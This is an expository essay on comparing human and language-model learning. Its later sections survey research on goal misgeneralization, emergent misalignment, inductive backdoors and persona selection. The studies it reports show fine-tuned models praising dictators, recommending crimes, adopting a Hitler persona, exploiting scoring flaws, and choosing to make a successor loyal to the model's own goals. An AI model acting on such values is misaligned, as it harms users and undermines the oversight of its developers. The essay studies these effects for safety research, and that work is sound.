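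The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He tested two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, with prompts that began with a few examples. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that with two examples, the 7-billion-weight version did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-weight version beat them on almost all the nested structures. Both improved considerably with eight examples. Millière and Rathkopf note that the models also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

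Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so the difference between the two studies could come from size as well as from the examples. The improvement from two examples to eight is cleaner evidence because it occurred within the same models, and it shows that their scores with little preparation understated what they could do. Other differences remained, such as language, since the human experiment that Lakretz and colleagues followed was in Italian and their own test was in English.

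Giving people and models equal practice also didn't make their memory equal. Lappin attributes the models' advantage to their exact access to the whole prompt, while people have to hold a long sentence in mind. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can follow nested grammar, but not that people know the grammar less well. People might have done better with a pencil and time to mark the subjects.

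### What to match and what to report

Human scores also depend on the test conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people 960 image questions from ten benchmarks. People answered 66.9 percent correctly when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before getting the question, and 81.0 percent when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the lower human score and only 6 beat the higher one.

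Readers usually can't tell which kind of human score a paper reports. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced such benchmarks, and 52 gave no human baseline. Another 28 gave a score but not the number of participants. Only one paper mentioned a time limit, and only one mentioned the screen resolution.

**Input format.** V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human accuracy of 98.95 percent. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, people never exceeded 60.6 percent on a sample of its questions, although each had only two possible answers. A likely reason is that participants saw the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in. Kang and colleagues recommend allowing people to zoom, or stating that the display limited their score. The number of answer options also affects accuracy, partly because more options make guessing harder. When the researchers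 restored the original two to five options on 192 questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points for people and 18 to 26 for models.

Asking a model a question can test a skill beyond the one being measured. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". The researcher can ask the model which sentence is better, or compare the probabilities it gives them. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2024 study in which comparing probabilities often gave better results. Answering the question requires an explicit judgment about grammar, which is easy for most adults but may be a separate skill for a small model.

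Practice examples can give a model too much help as well as too little, because it may learn the tested pattern from them. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) describes a study of 31 models whose practice examples left out every structure in the test. This makes sense for measuring what a model could already do, but to measure how fast it learns, both the model and the people should get relevant examples.

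**Memory and tools.** Language models can do well at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" In one study they got worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and the researchers concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which those models did badly without a programming tool, while a person can look back at the new alphabet. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 similarly depended on whether the harness preserved its earlier reasoning.

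The closest equivalent to a person's time limit is a limit on how much computing a model can do before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small experimental model that had to decide whether "too big" referred to glow sticks or jars in a sentence about making lamps. It favored the wrong answer after a few internal steps and the right one after more, with no change in its weights. There is no agreed way to convert a person's minutes into a model's computing, so the best an evaluator can do is set a limit on some basis, such as equal time or equal cost, and report both the limit and the basis.

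**Incentives.** An animal may fail the mirror test for self-recognition because it doesn't care about the mark on its face. Payment can make people taking a test more careful. Evaluators can't pay a model, but they can explain the scoring to both people and models.

**Human sample.** *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems design experiments. Its 24 human participants had research experience related to their tasks, and the organisers paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They had the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems. This demanding baseline is appropriate for asking whether AI can replace an expert. Using it for claims about people in general would be an example of what *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation", or judging machines against an inflated picture of human ability.

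**Number of attempts.** *TasteVal* has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the baseline. If two people are equally able and their scores follow a bell curve, the better score will on average be about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The effect is just as strong for models. A model that solves a problem in 30 percent of attempts has an 83 percent chance of solving it at least once in five. Evaluators should therefore apply the same rule about attempts to people and models, or state how the rules differ.

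*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, covers many of these points. Developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and the test's conditions and resources. They should also report any difference between the human test and the model's. If there was no human baseline, they should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. Many details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

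Matching every condition exactly isn't always desirable. Firestone points out that psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money, because paying both in dollars would not make the experiment fairer. An evaluator sometimes has to give people and models different versions of a task so that both have a reasonable chance to show what they can do.

### Was evolution humanity's pretraining?

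Even a well-matched test leaves open how much each side had learned before it began, and the answer depends on the starting point. If we count from birth for people and from random weights for models, people seem to learn from far less data. A common reply is that evolution was humanity's pretraining. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A fair comparison of two learners counts everything that prepared them for the task.
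2. Pretraining prepared the model.
3. Evolution prepared the human brain.
4. Evolution and pretraining supplied the same kind of preparation.
5. So if the comparison counts pretraining, it must also count evolution.

Whether to count what people inherit through evolution depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer who wants to know how quickly someone will learn a new job has no reason to count it. Counting it is reasonable for anyone who wants to compare methods of learning, and it agrees with Chollet's condition that the learners have similar priors.

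There is good evidence that evolution prepares brains for particular tasks. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador explains that selection would favour innate ability because, other things being equal, a species born with 98 percent of its adult ability will lose fewer young and reproduce sooner than one that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest.

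It is much less clear that evolution and pretraining supplied the same kind of preparation. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds at most two bits, which limits the genome to about 0.75 gigabytes. A brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron takes about 36 bits, so a full list of where the connections lead would take around 450 terabytes, or 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

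Elman and his colleagues used this mismatch in the 1990s to argue that genes specify very little knowledge in the cortex. Zador accepts the mismatch but thinks the genome contains compressed rules for wiring the brain, and that these rules are enough to produce a great deal of innate behaviour. He calls the limit on the rules' size the "genomic bottleneck".

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) describes a computer model of this idea with two nested loops. The inner loop corresponds to an animal's learning, and the outer loop to evolution, which can pass on only a small description of the network. The results suggest that this limit favours simple, reusable circuits that can adapt to changes in the environment. Information that has to fit through a small genome may therefore be more general, and more useful in new situations, than the same amount of memorised detail.

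The bottleneck also makes it harder to decide how to "count" evolution. Vast numbers of animals lived and died to produce the human genome, but the genome holds less than a gigabyte of data. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, takes up about 140 gigabytes. Pretraining supplied far more than evolution if we count what each process passed on, but evolution may have used more if we count trials. The argument works best when we count trials, but the number of trials measures how wasteful evolution was, not how much a person knows at birth.

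### Skills too recent to have evolved

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a different objection in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said evolution may well explain why people are so good at seeing, hearing and moving. Teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours, for instance, but they start with excellent vision. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people still learn them reliably and from few examples. This suggests to him that "people might have just better machine learning, period."

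This is a strong argument against the idea that people inherit knowledge of these subjects. But evolution may still have supplied the better way of learning, which could easily fit in the genome. A program that trains a language model can be a few hundred lines long, while the weights it produces fill many gigabytes.

People may also learn new subjects by reusing old abilities, such as their sense of approximate number or of distance and direction. They also invented mathematical notations and programming languages that other people could learn, and dropped many that were too difficult. How quickly people learn mathematics and programming therefore depends partly on how well these subjects suit them.

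Sutskever's view that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" also predates the high scores on ARC-AGI-3. But those scores measure learning within a single game, and he was also talking about training, where models still see enormous numbers of examples.

If evolution's main contribution was a way of learning, its closest counterpart in AI is the network's design and training method, not pretraining. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, partly disagrees. He told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that pretraining is "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives a model enough built-in ability to learn from rewards later. Patel replied that evolution provides the algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge.

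Karpathy answered that pretraining both fills the network with facts and produces the internal machinery for solving problems and learning from a prompt. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep the machinery, because he suspects that models rely too much on memory when given something unfamiliar. If he is right, pretraining resembles evolution in supplying an ability to learn, but it also adds a large store of knowledge that people don't inherit, so the premise that both supply the same kind of preparation is only half true. Nobody has yet separated the facts from the machinery in a large model well enough to say how much each contributes.

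Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training systems through reward), rejects the comparison altogether. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, while a language model learns from examples of what people did. He also denied that pretraining gives a model prior knowledge. He argued that a prior must be an early guess about some truth, and that text prediction has no goal that would make one response right.

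Sutton's requirement is stricter than the usual meaning of "prior". Pretraining can help a model with later tasks that have right answers, such as a mathematical problem or one of ARC's grid puzzles. But Sutton's point about animals is a good reason not to treat pretraining as a model of childhood, since most of what an infant learns doesn't come with an example of the right action.

### Data budgets

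BabyLM's limit of 100 million words is a reasonable upper figure for the language a child encounters. The recordings of the boy with the head-mounted camera allow a rough check. They contain 37,500 utterances and cover about 1 percent of his waking hours. If the rest of his waking hours were similar and an utterance averages four words, he heard about 15 million words in 19 months, or nearly 10 million a year. His parents may have recorded him at talkative moments, so the real figure could be lower.

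According to Patel, Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Developers of the leading models in 2026 rarely publish this number, so Llama 3 is a dated but useful reference. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the total is roughly 11 trillion words, about 110,000 times BabyLM's upper limit. Someone who heard 10 million words a year would need more than a million years to hear that many.

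The comparison looks very different if it includes vision. By a common estimate, each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child who has been awake for 16,000 hours by age four has therefore received about 140 terabytes through both eyes. Llama 3's training text, at about four bytes a token, comes to 60 terabytes.

| | Language | Raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Up to 100 million words | About 140 terabytes through the eyes by age four |
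| Llama 3 | About 11 trillion words | About 60 terabytes of text |

Which ratio is relevant depends on the skill being measured. Most of what the eyes send is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next, and a view of a kitchen contains almost nothing about which verb form goes with a plural noun. The number of words is therefore the better measure for grammar, and children need far fewer than machines do. For knowing how objects fall, the visual figure is more relevant, and the child receives more data.

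Zador mentions a system trained to answer questions about images using more than ten million question-answer pairs. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get that many answers. So children can't learn to see mainly from labelled examples, but this doesn't show that they learn from little data.

The number of tokens a model is trained on is also a poor measure of how much it retains. Patel calculates that Llama 3's weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per training token. By contrast, the model stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in the current prompt. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the prompt to working memory. This difference may partly explain why two example sentences could help Chinchilla even though it had already been trained on an enormous amount of grammatical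 English.

### Where culture and schooling belong

Culture, like evolution, accumulates over many generations, but people acquire it after birth. Patel's example, from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, is Arctic seal hunting. It involves so many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could work them all out alone. Each generation has to copy its elders and can then make small improvements. This knowledge counts as experience if we start counting at birth, but as part of the prior if we start when an adult is about to take a test.

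Sutton agrees with this account of culture but calls it "a small thing on top of" trial-and-error learning. He regards formal schooling as an exception that a theory of learning shouldn't be based on, and points out that squirrels learn about the world without it. That is a fair position for studying what all animals have in common. It doesn't work for most comparisons between people and language models, because these test reading, mathematics, programming and science, and a person without schooling would fail nearly all of them.

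A fair comparison should treat learning from culture the same way for people and machines. A language model's training text is mostly a product of culture, and it includes textbooks, worked solutions and explanations written for students. If that text counts as the model's experience, lessons and books should count as the person's. Neither had to invent algebra, so it would be inconsistent to count the centuries of work behind it for only one of them.

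The quality of teaching also matters, and a word count doesn't measure it. A good teacher notices a particular student's mistake and chooses the next example to correct it. That example may teach the student more than thousands of random ones. Engineers also help models by selecting and ordering their training data, but that help is very different in kind.

### One pair of results from three starting points

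The results on nested grammar can serve as an example. If the person is 20 years old and has heard or read 10 million words a year, that is 200 million words in total. DeepMind trained the larger version of Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words.

| Learning counted from | What the person received | What Chinchilla received | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start of the test | Instructions, training and feedback | Two example sentences | Who follows nested sentences better after a short introduction? | Chinchilla, in almost all cases |
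| Birth, or random weights | About 200 million words, and everything else in 20 years of life | About a trillion words | Who needed less language to become this good? | The person, by a factor of about 5,000 |
| Before evolution, or before any engineering | All of the above, and the genome that evolution produced | All of the above, and the work of the people who designed the model and wrote its text | How much had to happen before such a learner could exist? | Unknown, because there is no common unit |

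The factor of 5,000 is rough. Both learners probably reached their level of grammar well before the end of the period counted, but nobody measured when. Chinchilla also reached a higher level, and a proper comparison would use the same level for both.

In the last row, evolution is part of both histories. The people who designed Chinchilla and those who wrote its training text had evolved brains, and such brains produced the grammar in that text. Anyone who adds evolution to the human side must therefore add it to the model's side too.

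## How a model's starting point shapes the values it learns

A model's starting point can affect its goals as well as its skills. Developers train a system by rewarding the intended behaviour or giving examples of it, but a system with a different goal would often behave the same way in training. The data can't distinguish between these goals, just as the emeralds observed so far fit both "green" and "grue", so the learner's inductive bias helps determine which goal it learns.

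*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system acts competently in new situations but pursues an unintended goal that fit its training data. Suppose every parcel in a delivery robot's training went to the top floor. If the robot gets stuck on an unfamiliar staircase, its skill has failed to generalize. If it climbs the stairs easily but takes a ground-floor resident's parcel to the top, its skill has generalized but the intended goal hasn't. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) argues that the second failure may be more dangerous, because the system can use its skill to cause very bad outcomes.

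They define the difference by comparing two explanations of a system's path through a test, τ. One explanation treats the system as an agent with some goal *R*, and the other treats it as a device that follows some fixed rule *d* without a goal:

p(τ | agent) = Σ p(τ | *R*) · η(*R*)

p(τ | device) = Σ p(τ | *d*) · η(*d*)

Here η is a prior over possible goals or rules, which the evaluator must supply. If the agent explanation makes the path more probable but the system earns little reward, the system has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, a program that went to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.99 of being an agent, compared with 0.07 for a program that got stuck when its starting position changed. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to specify outside such toy worlds.

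### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on many computer-generated levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the far right. They then moved the coin to a random place in each level. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

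Counting collected coins understates the failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels. A baseline agent, which shows how often a player gets the coin without aiming for it, got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

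Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and a larger share reduced it further. By the 2023 baseline, an agent that ignored the coin would have missed it in about 45 percent of the altered levels, or 0.9 percent of all levels. The bias towards running right therefore determined the outcome when the training levels didn't distinguish getting the coin from running right, but a difference of less than 1 percent in reward largely overcame it.

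Other biases were harder to train away. In a maze game, the agent learned to go to the top right corner, where the researchers had always put a piece of cheese. When they scattered the cheese around that corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese was spread over quite a large area. In CoinRun, by contrast, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to collect coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level.

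A second maze experiment removed location as a clue. The agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the network and its training method.

Two parts of one agent can learn different goals. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was in view. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases. Because both parts had learned from the same levels, Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to the inductive biases of the actor and critic.

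### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The CoinRun agent learned only from its game, but a language model has already learned from descriptions of a vast number of people and their motives before fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

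Their controls suggest that insecure code alone was not the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and models fine-tuned on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the user had requested it for a security course. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), broad misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in code.

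GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions, at 20 percent on one set of eight and 6 percent on another set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues chose the eight after seeing interesting answers but chose the 48 in advance. The 6 percent figure is therefore the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

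OpenAI researchers found the same effect with other kinds of training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every incorrect dataset caused broad misalignment, and the matching datasets of correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

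Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. This makes it unlikely that the fine-tuning merely weakened earlier safety training. They also rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers without showing it any. It became misaligned too, although a reward carries far less information than a written example. They suggest that the training may have drawn on something the model already represented.

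Later replications were less consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only two became more misaligned from insecure code both times, and each had more than 200 billion weights. However, smaller models can develop the effect from other data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced it in a 14-billion-weight model using risky financial advice.

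The result of the security-course control also doesn't hold in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned that same 14-billion-weight model on code, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, while those trained on the code with an educational purpose did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. Implied intent may matter less in a model of this size, or the effect may be too weak there to measure.

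Wang and colleagues used 200 benign examples to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Rao and colleagues seemed to need only 40, but their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. A quick recovery is therefore weak evidence that a model's original values remained intact.

### Why the general solution is easier to learn

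A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave as before. This narrow solution fits the training data, so it isn't obvious why models become broadly misaligned instead. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026).

They first had to produce both solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning gave them the general one. For the narrow one, they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects:

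total loss = loss on the bad advice + λ · (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects).

The loss on the bad advice measures how poorly the model predicts the training answers. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A model can make this total small only by giving bad medical advice and answering other questions much as it did before. The fine-tuned model did this, so it could learn the narrow solution, even though ordinary training didn't lead to it.

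The researchers found they could represent each solution as a direction in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. Adding that direction to the activations produced the corresponding behaviour. With both solutions in the same form, the researchers compared them in three ways.

- **Efficiency** is how low the loss on the bad advice gets for a change of a given size. The general solution achieved a lower loss.
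- **Stability** is how well a solution keeps working when random noise disturbs it. Noise raised the loss of the narrow solution more.
- **Fit with pretraining** is how much a direction affects the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text. The general direction had more influence, which suggests that it matches a distinction the model already used.

This comes close to measuring an inductive bias over values directly. Both solutions produce the trained behaviour, so the examples of bad advice can't explain why training favours one of them. The first two measures also suggest how the bias works. Training reduces the loss in small steps, which favours a direction that reduces it a lot with little change to the network. The steps are noisy, so a fragile solution is also harder to reach and keep. The third measure, which is more indirect, connects the preference to pretraining, but only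 an experiment that changed the pretraining could show that pretraining caused it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the narrow solution without using a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time, hoping that some runs would settle on a narrower change. No run was clearly better aligned than the others at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

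Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that, on average, the models had learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding task before broad misalignment appeared. This order seems to count against the idea that the general solution is easier, since one might expect an easier solution to appear first. But a model can be close to its final skill at a task while its loss is still falling, and the general change may be what lowers the loss further. A small general change could also be present before a test detects it. Their practical conclusion holds either way. In five of the seven runs that had shown broad misalignment, stopping early avoided it with at least 90 percent of the task learned.

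### Changing what pretraining teaches about AI

Researchers can test the influence of pretraining by changing it and keeping later training the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four language models of 6.9 billion weights each. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI.

One of the four models was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9 percent of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described systems that behaved well.

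To test each model, the researchers told it that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice between two actions. In one question, the model was designing its successor and could make the new system loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers had written synthetic documents about situations like those in the 2,671 questions from articles, but none for the 1,503 questions from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

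| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions matters most, because it can't come from documents written for those questions. But the documents often explained why an AI had rejected the bad option, so the model may have learned to recognise the answer a safety researcher would approve of. A test with two written options can't distinguish that from a more general change in behaviour.

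The differences shrank after identical post-training but did not disappear. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on stories of good AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on stories of bad AI also did better than the ordinary one, so a bad prior doesn't always lead to a worse result. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress a behaviour more easily if the model has seen many examples of it.

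The timing of the extra text may also matter. When Tice and colleagues added the good stories only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training, the final model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when they spread the stories throughout. They conclude that developers can get most of the benefit by adding the stories late.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about values. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for a model to follow, and used a separate model to add short first-person reflections based on it to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. One model of 3 billion weights was trained on these reflections throughout pretraining, and another only near the end. Both were trained on the same tokens, so the main difference was the order.

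The model trained on the reflections from the beginning followed the constitution better and made safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other model ranked learning and creativity highest. The first model's advantage on risky dilemmas was about 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 points in a smaller pair of models with less pretraining. But adding the reflections late was enough to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

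The two studies may disagree because they tested different things. Tice and colleagues' stories describe what AI systems do in particular kinds of situations, which a model might learn late in training. A change in how a model ranks values may need more time to affect the rest of what it learns. The models, texts and tests all differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

The reflections that Minder and colleagues added early in training helped less when the post-training examples didn't match the reflections' style and values. Post-training apparently has to connect the assistant's behaviour to what the model learned in pretraining.

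### The persona account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general explanation for results like these. To predict text well, a model has to learn what different kinds of people and characters are likely to write. Post-training then draws out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, bad advice in the fine-tuning data is evidence about the Assistant's character, so the model shifts towards a character that would give such advice.

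Bayes' rule shows how this could favour the general solution. In the invented example below, a helpful character gives insecure code without a warning 1 percent of the time, and the other two characters each do so 50 percent of the time.

| Character | Before any examples | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 98.9% | 64% | 3.5% | 0.07% |
| Malicious in general | 1.0% | 32% | 88% | 91% |
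| Helpful, but malicious about code | 0.1% | 3% | 9% | 9% |

The examples soon rule out the helpful character, but they never change the ten-to-one odds between the other two. Those odds come from the prior, and fiction and history presumably contain many more general villains than people who are kind except when they program. If the user asks for insecure code for a course, all three characters would supply it, so the probabilities don't change. Real fine-tuning takes many more examples and does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, so the table illustrates only the logic.

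The clearest behavioural evidence comes from training data that contain no bad behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then behaved in other contexts as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. They fine-tuned another model on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, none of which identified him on its own. That model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. The 90 facts did not include his political views, so the model must have learned those earlier.

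Evidence from inside models also supports this. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features. They found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer a model after post-training.

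Nadaf looked for such a structure in a model that had not yet been fine-tuned on harmful data. He gave the model the same text twice, describing the speaker as reckless once and careful once, and recorded how its activations differed. Much of the difference lay along the same directions across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent of answers to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the shared directions to the original model's activations, with no fine-tuning, produced broad misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers.

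But the blocked model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on. Nadaf may therefore have removed the model's ability to represent any reckless adviser, not just the link between one subject and the rest. He worked with one model that had already been through post-training, so he can't tell whether the structure came from pretraining.

The effect of examples also depends on whose behaviour they appear to show. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment that put eight pieces of risky financial advice in a model's prompt. When they appeared as the assistant's earlier answers, 32.4 percent of its scored answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 0.7 percent when the same text appeared as documents. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced features that cause misalignment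 to web texts about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on those texts reliably caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on the texts themselves did not.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a related result about characters that a model plays on request. The researchers first trained a model to respond as it normally would even when prompted to play a "Competitor". They then trained it, in that role, to exploit flaws in how a task was scored. The gap measuring how confined this behaviour was to the role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. Training in a role generalized more broadly when the role was closer to the model's usual character.

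*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that took on traits after fine-tuning only on third-person stories about people who resembled the models. The reasoning in the table would not lead us to expect this change, because such stories aren't direct evidence of what the Assistant is like. Some of the effect may come from the model using the same internal features for similar characters, which wouldn't require it to infer who is speaking.

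### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that fine-tuning simply generalizes to prompts that resemble the training data, and they reject the persona account. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the centre of the training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Before fine-tuning, the models showed almost no such pattern.

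Li and colleagues then changed the form of the training data but not its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into computer functions that returned the same advice. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. By contrast, telling a model to act evil made its answers harmful regardless of distance. They take this as evidence that emergent misalignment isn't a complete change of persona.

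Li and colleagues' results are good evidence against a complete switch of character, but a partial shift could also be stronger in familiar contexts. Distance predicts where a change will appear better than it explains what the change will be. For example, it doesn't explain why harmless facts about Hitler would lead to harmful views. The correlation also looks stronger than it otherwise would because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the network layer that gave the best result.

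They also challenge the idea that there is one general direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions learned from bad medical advice and from unpopular tastes in art and music had a cosine similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical. When they rewrote the tastes as code, the similarity to the medical direction fell to −0.12. In another model, removing the direction learned from insecure code made a version trained on medical advice more misaligned. These findings limit how far Soligo and colleagues' result extends, but a general solution can still be easier than a narrow one for each dataset, even if different datasets lead to different general solutions.

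Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found similar variety in behaviour. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. If fine-tuning selects characters, it must select several different ones. But an account that allows a new character for every result would predict very little.

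*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to represent distinct characters, as well as shift the model towards darker ones. The researchers asked models to answer questionnaires in different roles before and after harmful fine-tuning, with benign fine-tuning as a control. A model that has only moved to a new character should still be able to play the others well, whereas one that has become worse at representing distinct characters should give similar answers in every role.

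### Taught or selected

If a model has harmful values after fine-tuning, they could be new or they could have come from pretraining. The model's final behaviour can't show which. Nadaf's experiment comes closer because he identified the structure before the harmful training. But it doesn't settle the question, because a model might need its existing concept of recklessness to learn any reckless behaviour, including a new one.

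A cleaner experiment would control which traits go together in pretraining. Suppose researchers invent an unusual name for a common plant. In one pretraining collection, characters who use that name always hide their mistakes, in a second they always admit them, and in a third the name is unrelated to the behaviour. Each name and each behaviour appears equally often in all three collections, so only the pairings differ.

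The researchers would then give the three models the same post-training, check that they handle their mistakes the same way, and fine-tune each only to use the unusual name. If fine-tuning selects a character that pretraining supplied, the first model should start hiding its mistakes, the second should start admitting them, and the third should stay the same. If the name has some effect of its own, all three should change in the same direction.

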